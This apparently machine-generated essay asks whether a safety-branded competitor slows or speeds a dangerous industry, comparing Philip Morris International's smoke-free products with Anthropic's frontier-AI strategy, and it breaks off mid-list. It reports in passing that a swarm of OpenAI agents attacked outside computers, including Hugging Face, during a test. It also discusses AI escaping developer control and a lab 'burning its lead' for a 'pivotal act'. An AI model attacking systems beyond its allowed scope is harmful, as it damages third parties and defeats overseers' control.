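# Does a safety-branded competitor slow or speed a dangerous industry? Evidence from tobacco and frontier AI

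## The question and how to test it

A safety-branded competitor is a company that sells a dangerous product or technology and claims to be safer than its rivals. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, is one example. It announced the goal of a smoke-free world in 2016 (Edwards and Hoek, 2026, *PMI’s 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk ‘smoke-free world’ rhetoric*), and it still sells hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is another. Its founders warn that AI could do grave harm, and they build some of the most capable models in the world.

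People in public health and in AI disagree about whether companies like these make their industries less dangerous or more so. Tobacco has the longer record, with decades of sales figures and health studies, while Anthropic has existed only since 2021.

### Cigarettes and their substitutes

Smoking kills about 8 million people a year, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *E-cigarettes and harm reduction* (2024), and two out of three people who continue to smoke will die of a disease it causes. Nicotine keeps them smoking, but the College attributes the harm mainly to other parts of the smoke, such as tar particles and carbon monoxide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accordingly ranks products by whether they burn. Its *Nicotine Is Why Tobacco Products Are Addictive* lists burned tobacco as the most harmful, medicinal nicotine, such as gum and lozenges, as the least, and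 everything else in between.

Cigarette companies have long offered milder products, such as filtered and low-tar cigarettes. A filter is a plug at the mouth end that catches part of the tar. Low-tar cigarettes yield less tar when tested on a smoking machine. Both still burn tobacco, and smokers can undo much of the benefit by smoking harder. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) compares this habit to driving faster in a safer car.

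Other products produce no smoke. Snus is moist tobacco that the user tucks under the lip, mostly in Scandinavia, and nicotine pouches work the same way without the tobacco leaf. E-cigarettes turn a liquid, usually with nicotine in it, into an aerosol. Heated tobacco products warm a short tobacco stick without burning it. Heated tobacco is older than the current brands, and the Institute of Medicine discussed one such product, Eclipse, in 2001. The industry calls all of these reduced-risk products, but how much they reduce risk is disputed.

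Cigarette companies hold much of this market. Philip Morris International had about 23% of the world cigarette market outside China in 2025, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International*, a profile by University of Bath researchers. It also sells IQOS (heated tobacco), ZYN (pouches), VEEV (e-cigarettes) and snus. British American Tobacco makes a similar pitch under the slogan "A Better Tomorrow", according to the university's *Smoke and Mirrors*.

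How much Philip Morris International has changed depends on the measure. Smoke-free products made up 41.5% of its 2025 revenue, but its volumes were 607.4 billion cigarettes and 155.1 billion heated tobacco sticks, or nearly four cigarettes for every heated stick, according to its annual results (Philip Morris International, 2026). The mix is also not moving steadily in one direction. In the quarter reported in October 2026, sales of cigarettes and other burned products grew by 6.4% and smoke-free sales by 4.1%, according to Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing*.

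### Frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. To train a model, a lab uses many thousands of specialised chips to adjust a very large program until it handles text, code and images well. The lab then sells access to the model, which can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks by itself.

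The labs say openly that this carries risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, names several in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and a model that escapes its developers' control.

Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its leadership and set up a rival. Several of them, including Amodei, had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT, so the founders already knew how to make the industry's dangerous product.

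The two companies differ in what they offer as the safer product. A heated tobacco stick is physically unlike a cigarette, and a laboratory can measure the difference. Claude is the same sort of system as its rivals, so Anthropic's claim to be safer rests on how it trains, tests and guards its models, and on its willingness to hold one back.

### What "slow" and "speed" can mean

A company can change its industry's pace, meaning how soon more powerful or more attractive products arrive. It can change the volume, meaning how much people use the industry's products. Or it can change how much harm each unit of use does, such as a cigarette or an hour of work by an AI model.

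A competitor can make each product safer without slowing the industry. A heated tobacco stick may do less harm than a cigarette but still attract people who would otherwise have given up nicotine. An AI lab may put better safeguards on each model but, by competing, make the next model arrive months earlier.

For tobacco, volume and harm per unit are nearly all that matters, since nobody expects a sudden leap in what a cigarette can do. Pace matters far more for AI, because safeguards and laws take time to build and models keep improving in the meantime. Amodei says that leading the field helps his own company influence rivals, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

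### The world without the company

We can't judge such a company by what happened after it arrived, because the same thing might have happened without it. Philip Morris International's own cigarette target is an example. In 2020 the company announced that it aspired to cut its shipments to 550 billion cigarettes a year by 2025. *Analysis of Philip Morris International's aspirational target* (Mehegan et al., 2024) fitted three kinds of statistical model to shipments from 2008 to 2023 and found that the earlier trend alone would have taken shipments below that number, so hitting the target would have meant very little.

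It missed by about 10%. Shipments fell by roughly 30 billion cigarettes a year before the announcement and by only 3 to 4 billion a year afterwards, according to the University of Bath's *Cigarette shipment data casts doubts on tobacco industry claims of transformation*. This slowdown doesn't show that the smoke-free strategy sustained the cigarette business, either. Mehegan and colleagues found that cigarette sales stalled worldwide after 2020, and IQOS was already on sale during some of the years of fast decline.

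The company's effect is the difference between the world as it is and a world in which it never entered the industry. Nobody can observe that second world, so researchers have to estimate it, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Scientists at Philip Morris International built a simulation for this purpose. In *Modeling the Population Health Impact of Introducing a Modified Risk Tobacco Product*, Djurdjevic, Lee and colleagues (2018) estimated that the United States would avoid about 935,000 smoking deaths over 20 years if smoking vanished altogether, and between 517,000 and 780,000 if a product of the type the company sells replaced it completely. The second estimate is large because it assumes complete replacement, and whether that would happen is in dispute.

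"Never entered" also means something different for each company. Philip Morris International was selling cigarettes long before IQOS, so in its case the phrase means that it never launched IQOS. Another company might have launched a heated tobacco product anyway, but Philip Morris International has about 76% of that market by volume, so its absence would at least have left a large gap. For Anthropic, the phrase means that the company was never founded. Its researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful or faster, and its investors' money might have gone to other labs.

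Amodei accepts this standard. He says the aim was for the world to face less danger from AI than it would without Anthropic. That is the right test, but a company can claim to have passed it with little risk of being contradicted.

### A break-even test

Drug and tobacco researchers calculate total harm by multiplying a few factors. A 1995 working group, quoted in Marlatt's *Harm Reduction Come As You Are*, defined it as total use multiplied by the average harm per unit. The Institute of Medicine uses three factors: the harmfulness of each use, how intensively each person uses, and how many people use. It warns that the factors are not independent. If a product seems less dangerous, more people may start using it, fewer may quit, and some who had quit may start again.

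The same idea extends to a company that enters a market. What follows is an illustration, not a published model. Set the total harm without the company at 1. With the company, total harm is

(1 + g) × (1 − s·r − (1 − s)·q)

Here g is the growth in total activity that entry causes, and s is the entrant's share of activity after entry. The entrant's product does less harm per unit than the old product by a fraction r. The spillover, q, is the fraction by which rivals cut the harm of their own products because of the entrant's influence. The second bracket is the average harm per unit across the market. Entry helps if the whole expression is less than 1.

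Suppose the entrant takes 30% of the market (s = 0.3), its product is half as harmful (r = 0.5), and rivals make theirs a tenth less harmful (q = 0.1). The average harm per unit falls to 1 − 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.78. Total activity could then grow by about 28% before total harm returned to its original level, because 1 ÷ 0.78 is about 1.28. If rivals do not improve at all, the average is 0.85 and the limit drops to about 18%.

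Rivals hold 70% of the market in this example, so a small change in their conduct has a large effect. Their 10% improvement reduces total harm as much as cutting the harm of the entrant's own product by a further 23 percentage points. But if competition leads rivals to cut corners and their products become about 21% more harmful, the whole benefit is lost even if use doesn't grow.

The result also depends heavily on the entrant's share. Thirty percent is close to IQOS's share in Japan, which Philip Morris International puts at 32.6% of the nicotine market. Across the markets where the company sells IQOS, the product's share is 9.6% of cigarettes and heated sticks combined. With a 9.6% share, the same arbitrary r of 0.5 and no spillover, entry stops helping once total use grows by about 5%.

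With no spillover, the test is displacement, meaning use of the safer product in place of the more dangerous one. If the safer product does half the harm, at least half of its sales must replace the old product to keep total harm from rising. If it does a twentieth of the harm, one sale in twenty is enough. This is why some researchers worry little about new users of snus. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling study in which 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to cancel the health gain from one smoker who switched, which implies that snus removes 93% to 96% of the harm. The case for tolerating growth depends on the accuracy of that estimate and on smokers actually switching. FDA's *The Relative Risks of Tobacco Products* warns that using both e-cigarettes and cigarettes for long periods can be as harmful as smoking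 alone, or worse.

Riskier behaviour does not always cancel out a gain in safety. The Institute of Medicine describes a 1975 study that found drivers of safer cars took enough extra risks to cancel the benefit. Later research refuted it. People did speed more, but deaths and injuries still fell. One of the later studies found that air bags cut road deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, while deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose. A product can therefore reduce total harm while shifting some of it to people who never chose the product.

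The formula works for harms that add up user by user, such as lung cancer. It can also work for everyday harms from AI, such as fraud, if someone can define a unit. It works poorly for a disaster that one company can cause for everyone, because the worst lab could cause it even if the industry's average risk is low. It also treats pace crudely, counting a faster industry as more activity in a given period and ignoring the lost preparation time.

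### Where the answers part

Some people think a safety-branded competitor helps because it draws users to a less harmful product and pushes rivals to match its precautions, an effect Amodei calls a "race to the top". Others think it does harm because it speeds up the industry and brings in more users and money, when the industry would otherwise meet more resistance. A third view is that public rules decide the outcome, whatever the company intends.

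Under American tobacco law, a company that wants to market a product as less risky must generally show, according to the FDA, that the product significantly reduces harm to individual users and that it benefits the health of the population as a whole. The second requirement covers new users and people who would otherwise have quit. The Institute of Medicine held that regulators should worry more about wrongly accepting a product as safer than about wrongly rejecting one.

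The disagreement comes down to these points:

- whether the product really is safer, by how much, and whether anyone outside the company can check (r in the formula);
- whether people use it instead of the dangerous product or as well as it, and whether it brings in people who would have used neither (g);
- whether rivals copy the precautions, ignore them or cut their own to keep up (q, which can be negative);
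- whether one more capable competitor makes everyone move faster, a question that matters much more for AI than for cigarettes;
- whether regulators hold the company to its claims, or the company uses its reputation to shape the rules in its own favour;
- whether a respectable member makes the whole industry more acceptable and sets its critics against one another.

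## The case that a safety-branded competitor improves the industry

The case in favour is that a careful company can make a dangerous product less dangerous, even if it can't stop the product from existing. Many people will go on smoking whatever Philip Morris International does, and other labs will go on building AI whatever Anthropic does.

### The argument for a careful AI lab

Amodei gives the fullest current version of this case in his November 2026 essay. He joined the field in 2014 as a biologist who hoped AI would speed up medicine. By 2016 he was working on AI's risks and asking himself whether to be in the field. His answer has three main premises.

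One argument is that many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one lab's refusal would not prevent it. Amodei calls a halt infeasible, and also undesirable because it would give up large benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had similarly written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless, so Anthropic looked for a "middle way".

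The second premise, as Amodei argues, is that the probability of disaster depends on what developers do. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks good choices can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely.

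The third premise is that a careful company can change how its rivals build. If it couldn't, Anthropic would be only one safer supplier among several. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the aim was to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Anthropic is supposed to show that a careful lab can make money, so that market pressure pushes its rivals to be careful too. Amodei distinguishes this "race to the top" from rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

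Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts part of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks the argument depends mostly on the second premise. Mowshowitz says the strategy makes sense only if good practice and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If even the most careful lab falls well short of what is needed, raising the others to its standard doesn't help much.

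### How one lab could change the others

The simplest way for a safety-focused lab to improve the industry is to publish its methods for making models behave better, which rivals can adopt without repeating the research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an earlier statement of the company's strategy, lists several lines of such work. They include Constitutional AI, which has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. At the time, Anthropic generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, so that rivals would get the safety methods without help in building stronger systems.

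Some safety methods also make a model more useful and easier to sell. Anthropic counted this as an advantage. If customers value well-behaved models more, rivals have a commercial reason to spend money on making theirs behave well. But publishing such a method can also speed up product development across the industry.

Recruitment is the channel Amodei describes in most detail. Labs compete hard for a limited number of researchers, and many of those who chose Anthropic did so because of a particular practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". This can work even if their managers don't care about safety, as long as they want to hire the next candidate.

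The evidence for this is Amodei's own account, which does not name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for. A rival may then overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits. That mistake would usually do no harm, since it leads to more safety, but it makes the effect fragile, because rivals can drop the practice if they find they can hire well without it.

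Amodei says customers and the media sometimes exert the same kind of pressure. A bank or journalist who has seen one lab's safety report can ask the next lab for one. He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate them, and he thinks people underestimate them for that reason. But customers can also create the opposite pressure. Anthropic's models block so many biology questions that biologists joke about it, and rivals sometimes use this as a selling point, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), a report on Amodei's long public reply to one of his critics.

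Then there is research that, in Anthropic's view, only a frontier lab can do. Anthropic gave four reasons for this in 2023:

- the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability;
- some safety methods don't work at all on small models;
- researchers need to see how safety changes as models grow;
- if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, the proof will probably have to come from large models.

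Paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because much of the work involves retraining the model or examining its internals. Anthropic also argued that somebody has to learn how to build new safety research into products quickly. So even if no rival copied anything, the company could produce knowledge that the world would otherwise get later or not at all.

Finally, a safety-branded company can influence policy, because lawmakers listen to companies that matter commercially. CA23, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, attacks Anthropic at length in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), but includes policy influence among the arguments in its favour and says that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei gives the example of SB 53, California's AI safety law. He says that Anthropic played a key role in it when regulation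 was unpopular, and that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

A company can also test a rule on itself before asking for a law. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei's November essay extends this approach to risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Rivals will find it harder to call a requirement unworkable if a competitor already meets it.

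All these channels work better if the company visibly sacrifices something for safety, since anyone can claim to be careful. In his reply to the critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. For example, the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, Constantin reports, it gave access only to a few cyber-defence partners. Amodei thinks the delay gave up much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the nine decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Such decisions are better evidence that Anthropic is sincere than that it influences anyone else.

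### From near the front to the front

Anthropic's position on pushing the frontier has changed a good deal since 2023. That year, it said it wanted to avoid speeding up dangerous technology, but that if it fell far behind, its safety research would be about systems that no longer mattered. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, and began to release Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

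Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would follow the leaders rather than lead. One commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2023 essay, reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the front. That account is second-hand, and the essay contains no promise to stay behind, but it does say that Anthropic did not wish to advance the rate of progress in capabilities.

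By March 2024 Anthropic was presenting Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals' models on most common tests. Zarkesh (2026), who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until 2026, says in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing progress forward as desirable. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents, publishing valuable research and making real sacrifices, but is no longer confident that the world is better off for its existence.

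Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier has changed too. In 2023 it was mainly research access, which requires a lab to be close to the leaders but not ahead of them. In 2026 Amodei puts more weight on influence. He told Calvin, in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. This argument sets no limit on how far ahead a lab should try to be, because a bigger lead always means more influence. Calvin's complaints included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that better, and in a footnote to his November essay he says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

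Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field, but he does not estimate the size of that effect or of Anthropic's influence on rivals. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

Since September 2026 he has also called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers during a test that summer. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By his account, he is applying the same theory to different circumstances. The change looks larger to a reader who took the 2023 essay only as a plan to keep pace with others.

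### Nicotine without the smoke

The tobacco argument is older and starts with smokers rather than companies. Michael Russell, a psychiatrist who studied addiction at the Maudsley Hospital in London, wrote in the British Medical Journal in 1976, "People smoke for nicotine but they die from the tar." Low-tar cigarettes of the time usually delivered less nicotine too, so smokers smoked them harder. Russell proposed a cigarette with little tar and a medium amount of nicotine, which would satisfy smokers sooner and expose them to less poison.

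The next step was to remove the smoke. By 1991 Russell was arguing that tobacco-free nicotine products should be pleasant enough to compete with cigarettes on the open market, not just serve as medicines for people trying to quit. Smokers who couldn't or wouldn't give up nicotine would then have another source of it. Many of them had kept smoking despite being told to quit or die.

The Royal College of Physicians, whose 1962 report helped start Britain's campaign against smoking, took up this reasoning in 2007 and again in 2016. The 2016 report estimated that the long-term harm of e-cigarettes was unlikely to exceed about 5% of the harm of smoking, and recommended promoting them widely as a substitute. Whether or not that estimate is accurate, the argument requires only that e-cigarettes be much less harmful than cigarettes and that some smokers switch to them.

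Clive Bates, who directed the British campaign group Action on Smoking and Health from 1997 to 2003, used the argument to criticise regulators. In 2003 he and five co-authors asked the European Union to replace its ban on snus with limits on the toxic substances in all smokeless tobacco. Swedish men used a lot of snus, and they smoked less and had less lung cancer than other European men. On this view, banning the safer product protects the cigarette trade. Bates has since applied the same reasoning to taxes, flavour bans and health warnings that make e-cigarettes less attractive to smokers.

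None of this depends on who sells the product. The College's 2016 report backed e-cigarettes but warned that tobacco companies would probably use them to market cigarettes and undermine tobacco control.

### The cigarette company's version

Philip Morris International accepts the argument about smoke and adds that a cigarette company is well placed to get smokers to switch. A cleaner product saves lives only if smokers hear about it, can buy it easily and like it enough to stay with it. A cigarette company already has smokers as customers, knows what they like, has a place in the shops where they buy, and can pay for the research with its cigarette profits. By its own count, the company has spent more than $14 billion on smoke-free products since 2008.

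The company says it doesn't stop selling cigarettes because its customers would buy another brand. This is close to Amodei's first premise, and it is probably mostly true for a single company acting alone. The company's 2019 "Unsmoke" campaign advised people who don't smoke not to start, smokers to quit, and those who don't quit to change to something else.

Its executives have also said they want cigarettes to disappear. In 2016 André Calantzopoulos, then chief executive, said he hoped enough smokers would switch that the company and governments could plan a phase-out. In 2021 his successor, Jacek Olczak, suggested that Britain treat cigarettes like petrol cars and ban their sale from a set date. Under that plan, the company would first move its customers off cigarettes, and a ban covering all companies would then end the remaining sales.

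The company overstates its case when it claims that only a cigarette company can reach smokers, because others have reached them too. Independent firms built much of the early e-cigarette market. ZYN, the company's leading nicotine pouch, came from Swedish Match, which had left the cigarette business in 1999 and which Philip Morris International bought in 2022. It is plausible that in some countries a cigarette company can move smokers off cigarettes faster or in larger numbers than an outsider could, but this narrower claim needs sales evidence.

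### What both arguments need

Both cases depend on the product being safer in use, not just in the laboratory or the company's own reports, and on the added speed or growth being small compared with the gain in safety. They differ in where most of the benefit comes from.

In tobacco, the case depends on the new product replacing cigarettes. Smokers who switch completely to a far less harmful product benefit even if no other company changes anything, and the gain grows if rivals follow with cleaner products. But if smokers use the new product alongside cigarettes, or if most of its buyers would otherwise have used nothing, the company's access to smokers gives it no special claim to be helping.

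For AI, more of the benefit has to come from rivals. Suppose, for the everyday harms the break-even formula covers, that a careful lab has 30% of all use, its models do 20% less harm, and rivals cut their own harm by 20% because of its example. Average harm then falls by 20%, and total use could grow by 25% before total harm returned to its original level. If rivals don't respond, average harm falls by only 6%, and use could grow by only about 6%. These numbers are invented, but with a 30% share, most of the gain depends on what the other labs do.

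Displacement is also harder to define for AI. A company that uses Claude instead of a rival's model has switched, much as a smoker might. But the rival doesn't shrink the way a cigarette brand does when it loses smokers. It may raise more money and train a stronger model to win the customer back. Even a large market share for the careful lab gives little protection against the worst accidents unless the careless labs change as well.

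The "coming anyway" premise has a similar weakness. It is most convincing for a small company that joins a race already under way. Once the company is one of the leaders, it is building part of what is coming, and its rivals are hurrying partly in response to it.

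## The case that it makes the industry faster or harder to restrain

A safety-branded company can believe all of its own warnings and still make its industry more dangerous. Sincerity may even make this more likely, because people who trust their own motives are slower to question what they do.

Shaya Zarkesh sets out this view in a November 2026 letter to former colleagues. Zarkesh helped train Anthropic's models to operate computers and later led a research infrastructure team. After leaving, Zarkesh spent about three months talking to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.

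### From good intentions to a race

Zarkesh still thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere. They believed the world would be better off if the people building powerful AI understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. But if Anthropic's staff are those people, and its rivals are less careful, keeping Anthropic ahead looks altruistic.

A safeguard that slows the company down or loses it customers therefore seems to carry a safety risk too, because it may hand the lead to someone worse. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind, and blames competitive pressure for both examples in the letter. In the first, Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not store what a customer sends to the model or what comes back, then reversed the decision. In the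 second, it removed its promise to pause by itself under certain conditions.

The company also gains a reason to think badly of its rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead. If OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, turned out to be trustworthy, that justification would weaken. Zarkesh thinks individuals have a similar motive, because someone who took a job out of altruism will find it painful to consider that the work did harm. Thompson (2026), writing from outside the company, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety makes it feel entitled to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government.

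Cooperation then suffers. Several labs now say they want to slow AI progress so that safety work can catch up, but they would have to agree on what to limit and trust one another to comply. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and so roughly indicate how capable it is. Labs normally guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". Zarkesh concedes that a limit based on this measure might suit OpenAI commercially and that the measure is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do. But every other measure has flaws too, so a company that distrusts its rivals can always find a reasonable objection. *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, also describes Zarkesh's complaint that Amodei's November essay gave the disclosure only one sentence.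 Zarkesh says there that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you wanted to influence.

Zarkesh still gives Anthropic much credit. The company has worked with politicians on regulation and done much to make people aware of AI's risks. More recently, it has brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh doesn't ask Anthropic to close, but advises it to stop justifying its existence with a low opinion of everyone else.

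These sacrifices count against the strongest reading of the argument, because a company that always found a reason to protect its lead would not have delayed a training run. Anthropic could also have a motive to distrust its rivals and still be right to distrust them. IT之家 reports that Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's suspicion of OpenAI has historical reasons. A better test of bias would be whether Anthropic supports a binding limit that hurts it more than its rivals.

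Zarkesh separately argues that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by advancing the frontier itself and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has helped Chinese developers through distillation, which is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The letter contains no estimate of the size of these effects. A former employee is much better placed to describe how Anthropic makes decisions than to know what OpenAI or Google would have done without it.

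### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He said that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He thinks Anthropic's efforts are genuine, but that no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans unless governments step in or the labs slow down together.

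He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought many OpenAI staff had not yet taken in how serious the danger was, while Anthropic's staff had. He thought this trapped Anthropic's staff into continuing, because if the company didn't build the most powerful AI first, and as responsibly as possible, someone else would. Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»* reports that he also thought a private company should not be making such a decision in its internal chat.

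Other people had left AI labs with similar warnings, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, works on safety. He put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for ensuring that an AI more capable than humans would obey its creators.

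Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, for a different reason. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. Benton says this "is not about one particular company", and thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Labs that agreed to slow down could also face antitrust claims. Benton doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. Benton therefore joined METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, to show that outside checks can work, whereas Coxon left the industry altogether.

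Both accounts bear less directly on Anthropic than Zarkesh's does, because they describe a trap that would catch any lab. They count against Anthropic only if its presence makes the trap worse. But Anthropic's leaders can't treat them as complaints about other companies. When Amodei told a television interviewer that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, Coxon rejected the claim almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). So8res is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than the competition, but argues that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

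### The argument over Claude 3

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, people argued about how one lab speeds up another. Some who had talked to Amodei, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, had understood that the company would not advance the frontier. Critics on internet forums said the release was bad for "race dynamics", a phrase that conflated two different effects.

A lab can speed up the industry by leaking capabilities. Rivals can learn how to build a stronger model from the lab's published research, from querying its model many times, or from the news that something is possible. For example, when OpenAI announced that GPT could insert text into the middle of a passage, outsiders could guess how the company had trained it to do so. Leaks bring powerful AI closer, but they don't by themselves make rivals more careless.

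The other was pressure on rivals, which may release their next model early or move researchers and chips from safety to capabilities if they feel threatened. Suppose OpenAI brought a release forward by three months. The new model had to beat Claude 3, so OpenAI could not easily shorten training and might cut safety testing or product testing instead.

The forum writer who drew this distinction thought both effects were probably small. Claude 3 was not far ahead of GPT-4, which was a year old, and Google had published strong results for its model before Anthropic did. The writer did not expect OpenAI to release its next model any sooner, and guessed that leaks had brought advanced AI closer by at most three months. Commenters were more worried, because many users now believed that Claude was better than ChatGPT, and Altman might respond to that belief regardless of the test scores. How much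 testing a model needs is also a matter of judgement, so a company in a hurry can convince itself that less is enough.

The two effects have different remedies. A lab can reduce leaks by keeping its methods secret, but to avoid putting pressure on rivals it has to stay behind them, unless all the labs accept a common rule. The reassurance offered in 2024 is also less convincing now, because it rested on Claude 3 being only slightly ahead, and Anthropic has since become one of the leaders. The same writer thought that a model most of a year ahead of OpenAI's might make OpenAI rethink its plans and put far more into capabilities.

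### The tobacco critics' version

Public health critics of Philip Morris International are less willing to assume good faith. They point out that the company still earns more than half its revenue from cigarettes and other burned products, and that a safer product can protect that business in several ways.

A tobacco product sold as safer can keep smokers as customers. Someone who is thinking of quitting, or who can't smoke at work, may use heated tobacco during the day and still smoke in the evening. Such a product can also attract people who would never have smoked. Stanton Glantz, a longtime researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who helped make the industry's internal documents public, has argued that e-cigarettes keep many smokers from quitting and also draw in teenagers.

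The third benefit is political. In 2008, countries adopted guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty for protecting health policy from tobacco companies, citing a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. A company with a product that might help smokers has a new reason to ask governments for a meeting. Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath and her colleague Silvy Peeters studied internal company documents and concluded in 2015 that cigarette companies had seen harm reduction as a way to regain access to policymakers and scientists and to repair their reputations. Ruth Malone, who edited the journal *Tobacco Control* for many years, has argued for phasing out cigarette sales. Critics who want a phase-out see a company's promise to transform itself mainly as a way to delay one.

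The industry's history makes this suspicion reasonable. Low-tar cigarettes reassured many smokers who might otherwise have quit, and in the 1990s Philip Morris had a plan, Project Sunrise, to divide its opponents. But even if the motive is bad, a product's effect on health depends on what its buyers would otherwise have done. If people who buy heated sticks would otherwise have smoked just as many cigarettes or more, keeping them as customers does no extra damage to their health. The political argument has a similar gap. Cigarette companies lobbied successfully for decades without a much safer product, so critics need to show that the new one gives them access to policymakers they wouldn't otherwise have had.

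### Would the others have done it anyway?

In both industries, the case against the company depends on what others would have done without it. Philip Morris International prolongs smoking only if some of its customers would have quit, or some governments would have been stricter. If OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have raced just as hard, the pressure Zarkesh describes made little difference. The complaint about cooperation could still be valid, but it also assumes the rivals would have accepted a deal.

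When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and the industry would be less safe, according to The Straits Times. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) makes the argument in more detail. "SURA" is Alexander's name for the view that careful labs must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, even if the race goes on without them. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If nobody can get one, he wants a careful company in front because, unlike a lab that has already quit, it could stop just short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and "burn the lead". That means using its lead of some months to do safety research with its most advanced models, then releasing a safer system just before a reckless rival catches up.

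The plan needs a lead, and CA23 doubts that there will be much of one. In the LessWrong post on Anthropic's strategy, CA23 expects it to be less than a month. CA23 thinks that Anthropic is racing to the most capable AI it can control, and will then burn its lead and "gamble on a pivotal act", a decisive use of AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. The post calls this deeply flawed, but also gives reasons in its favour:

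- lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few complete plans for it;
- the plan might be the best available if there is almost no risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals;
- in everyday use, Anthropic's models already behave better than OpenAI's;
- people today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power.

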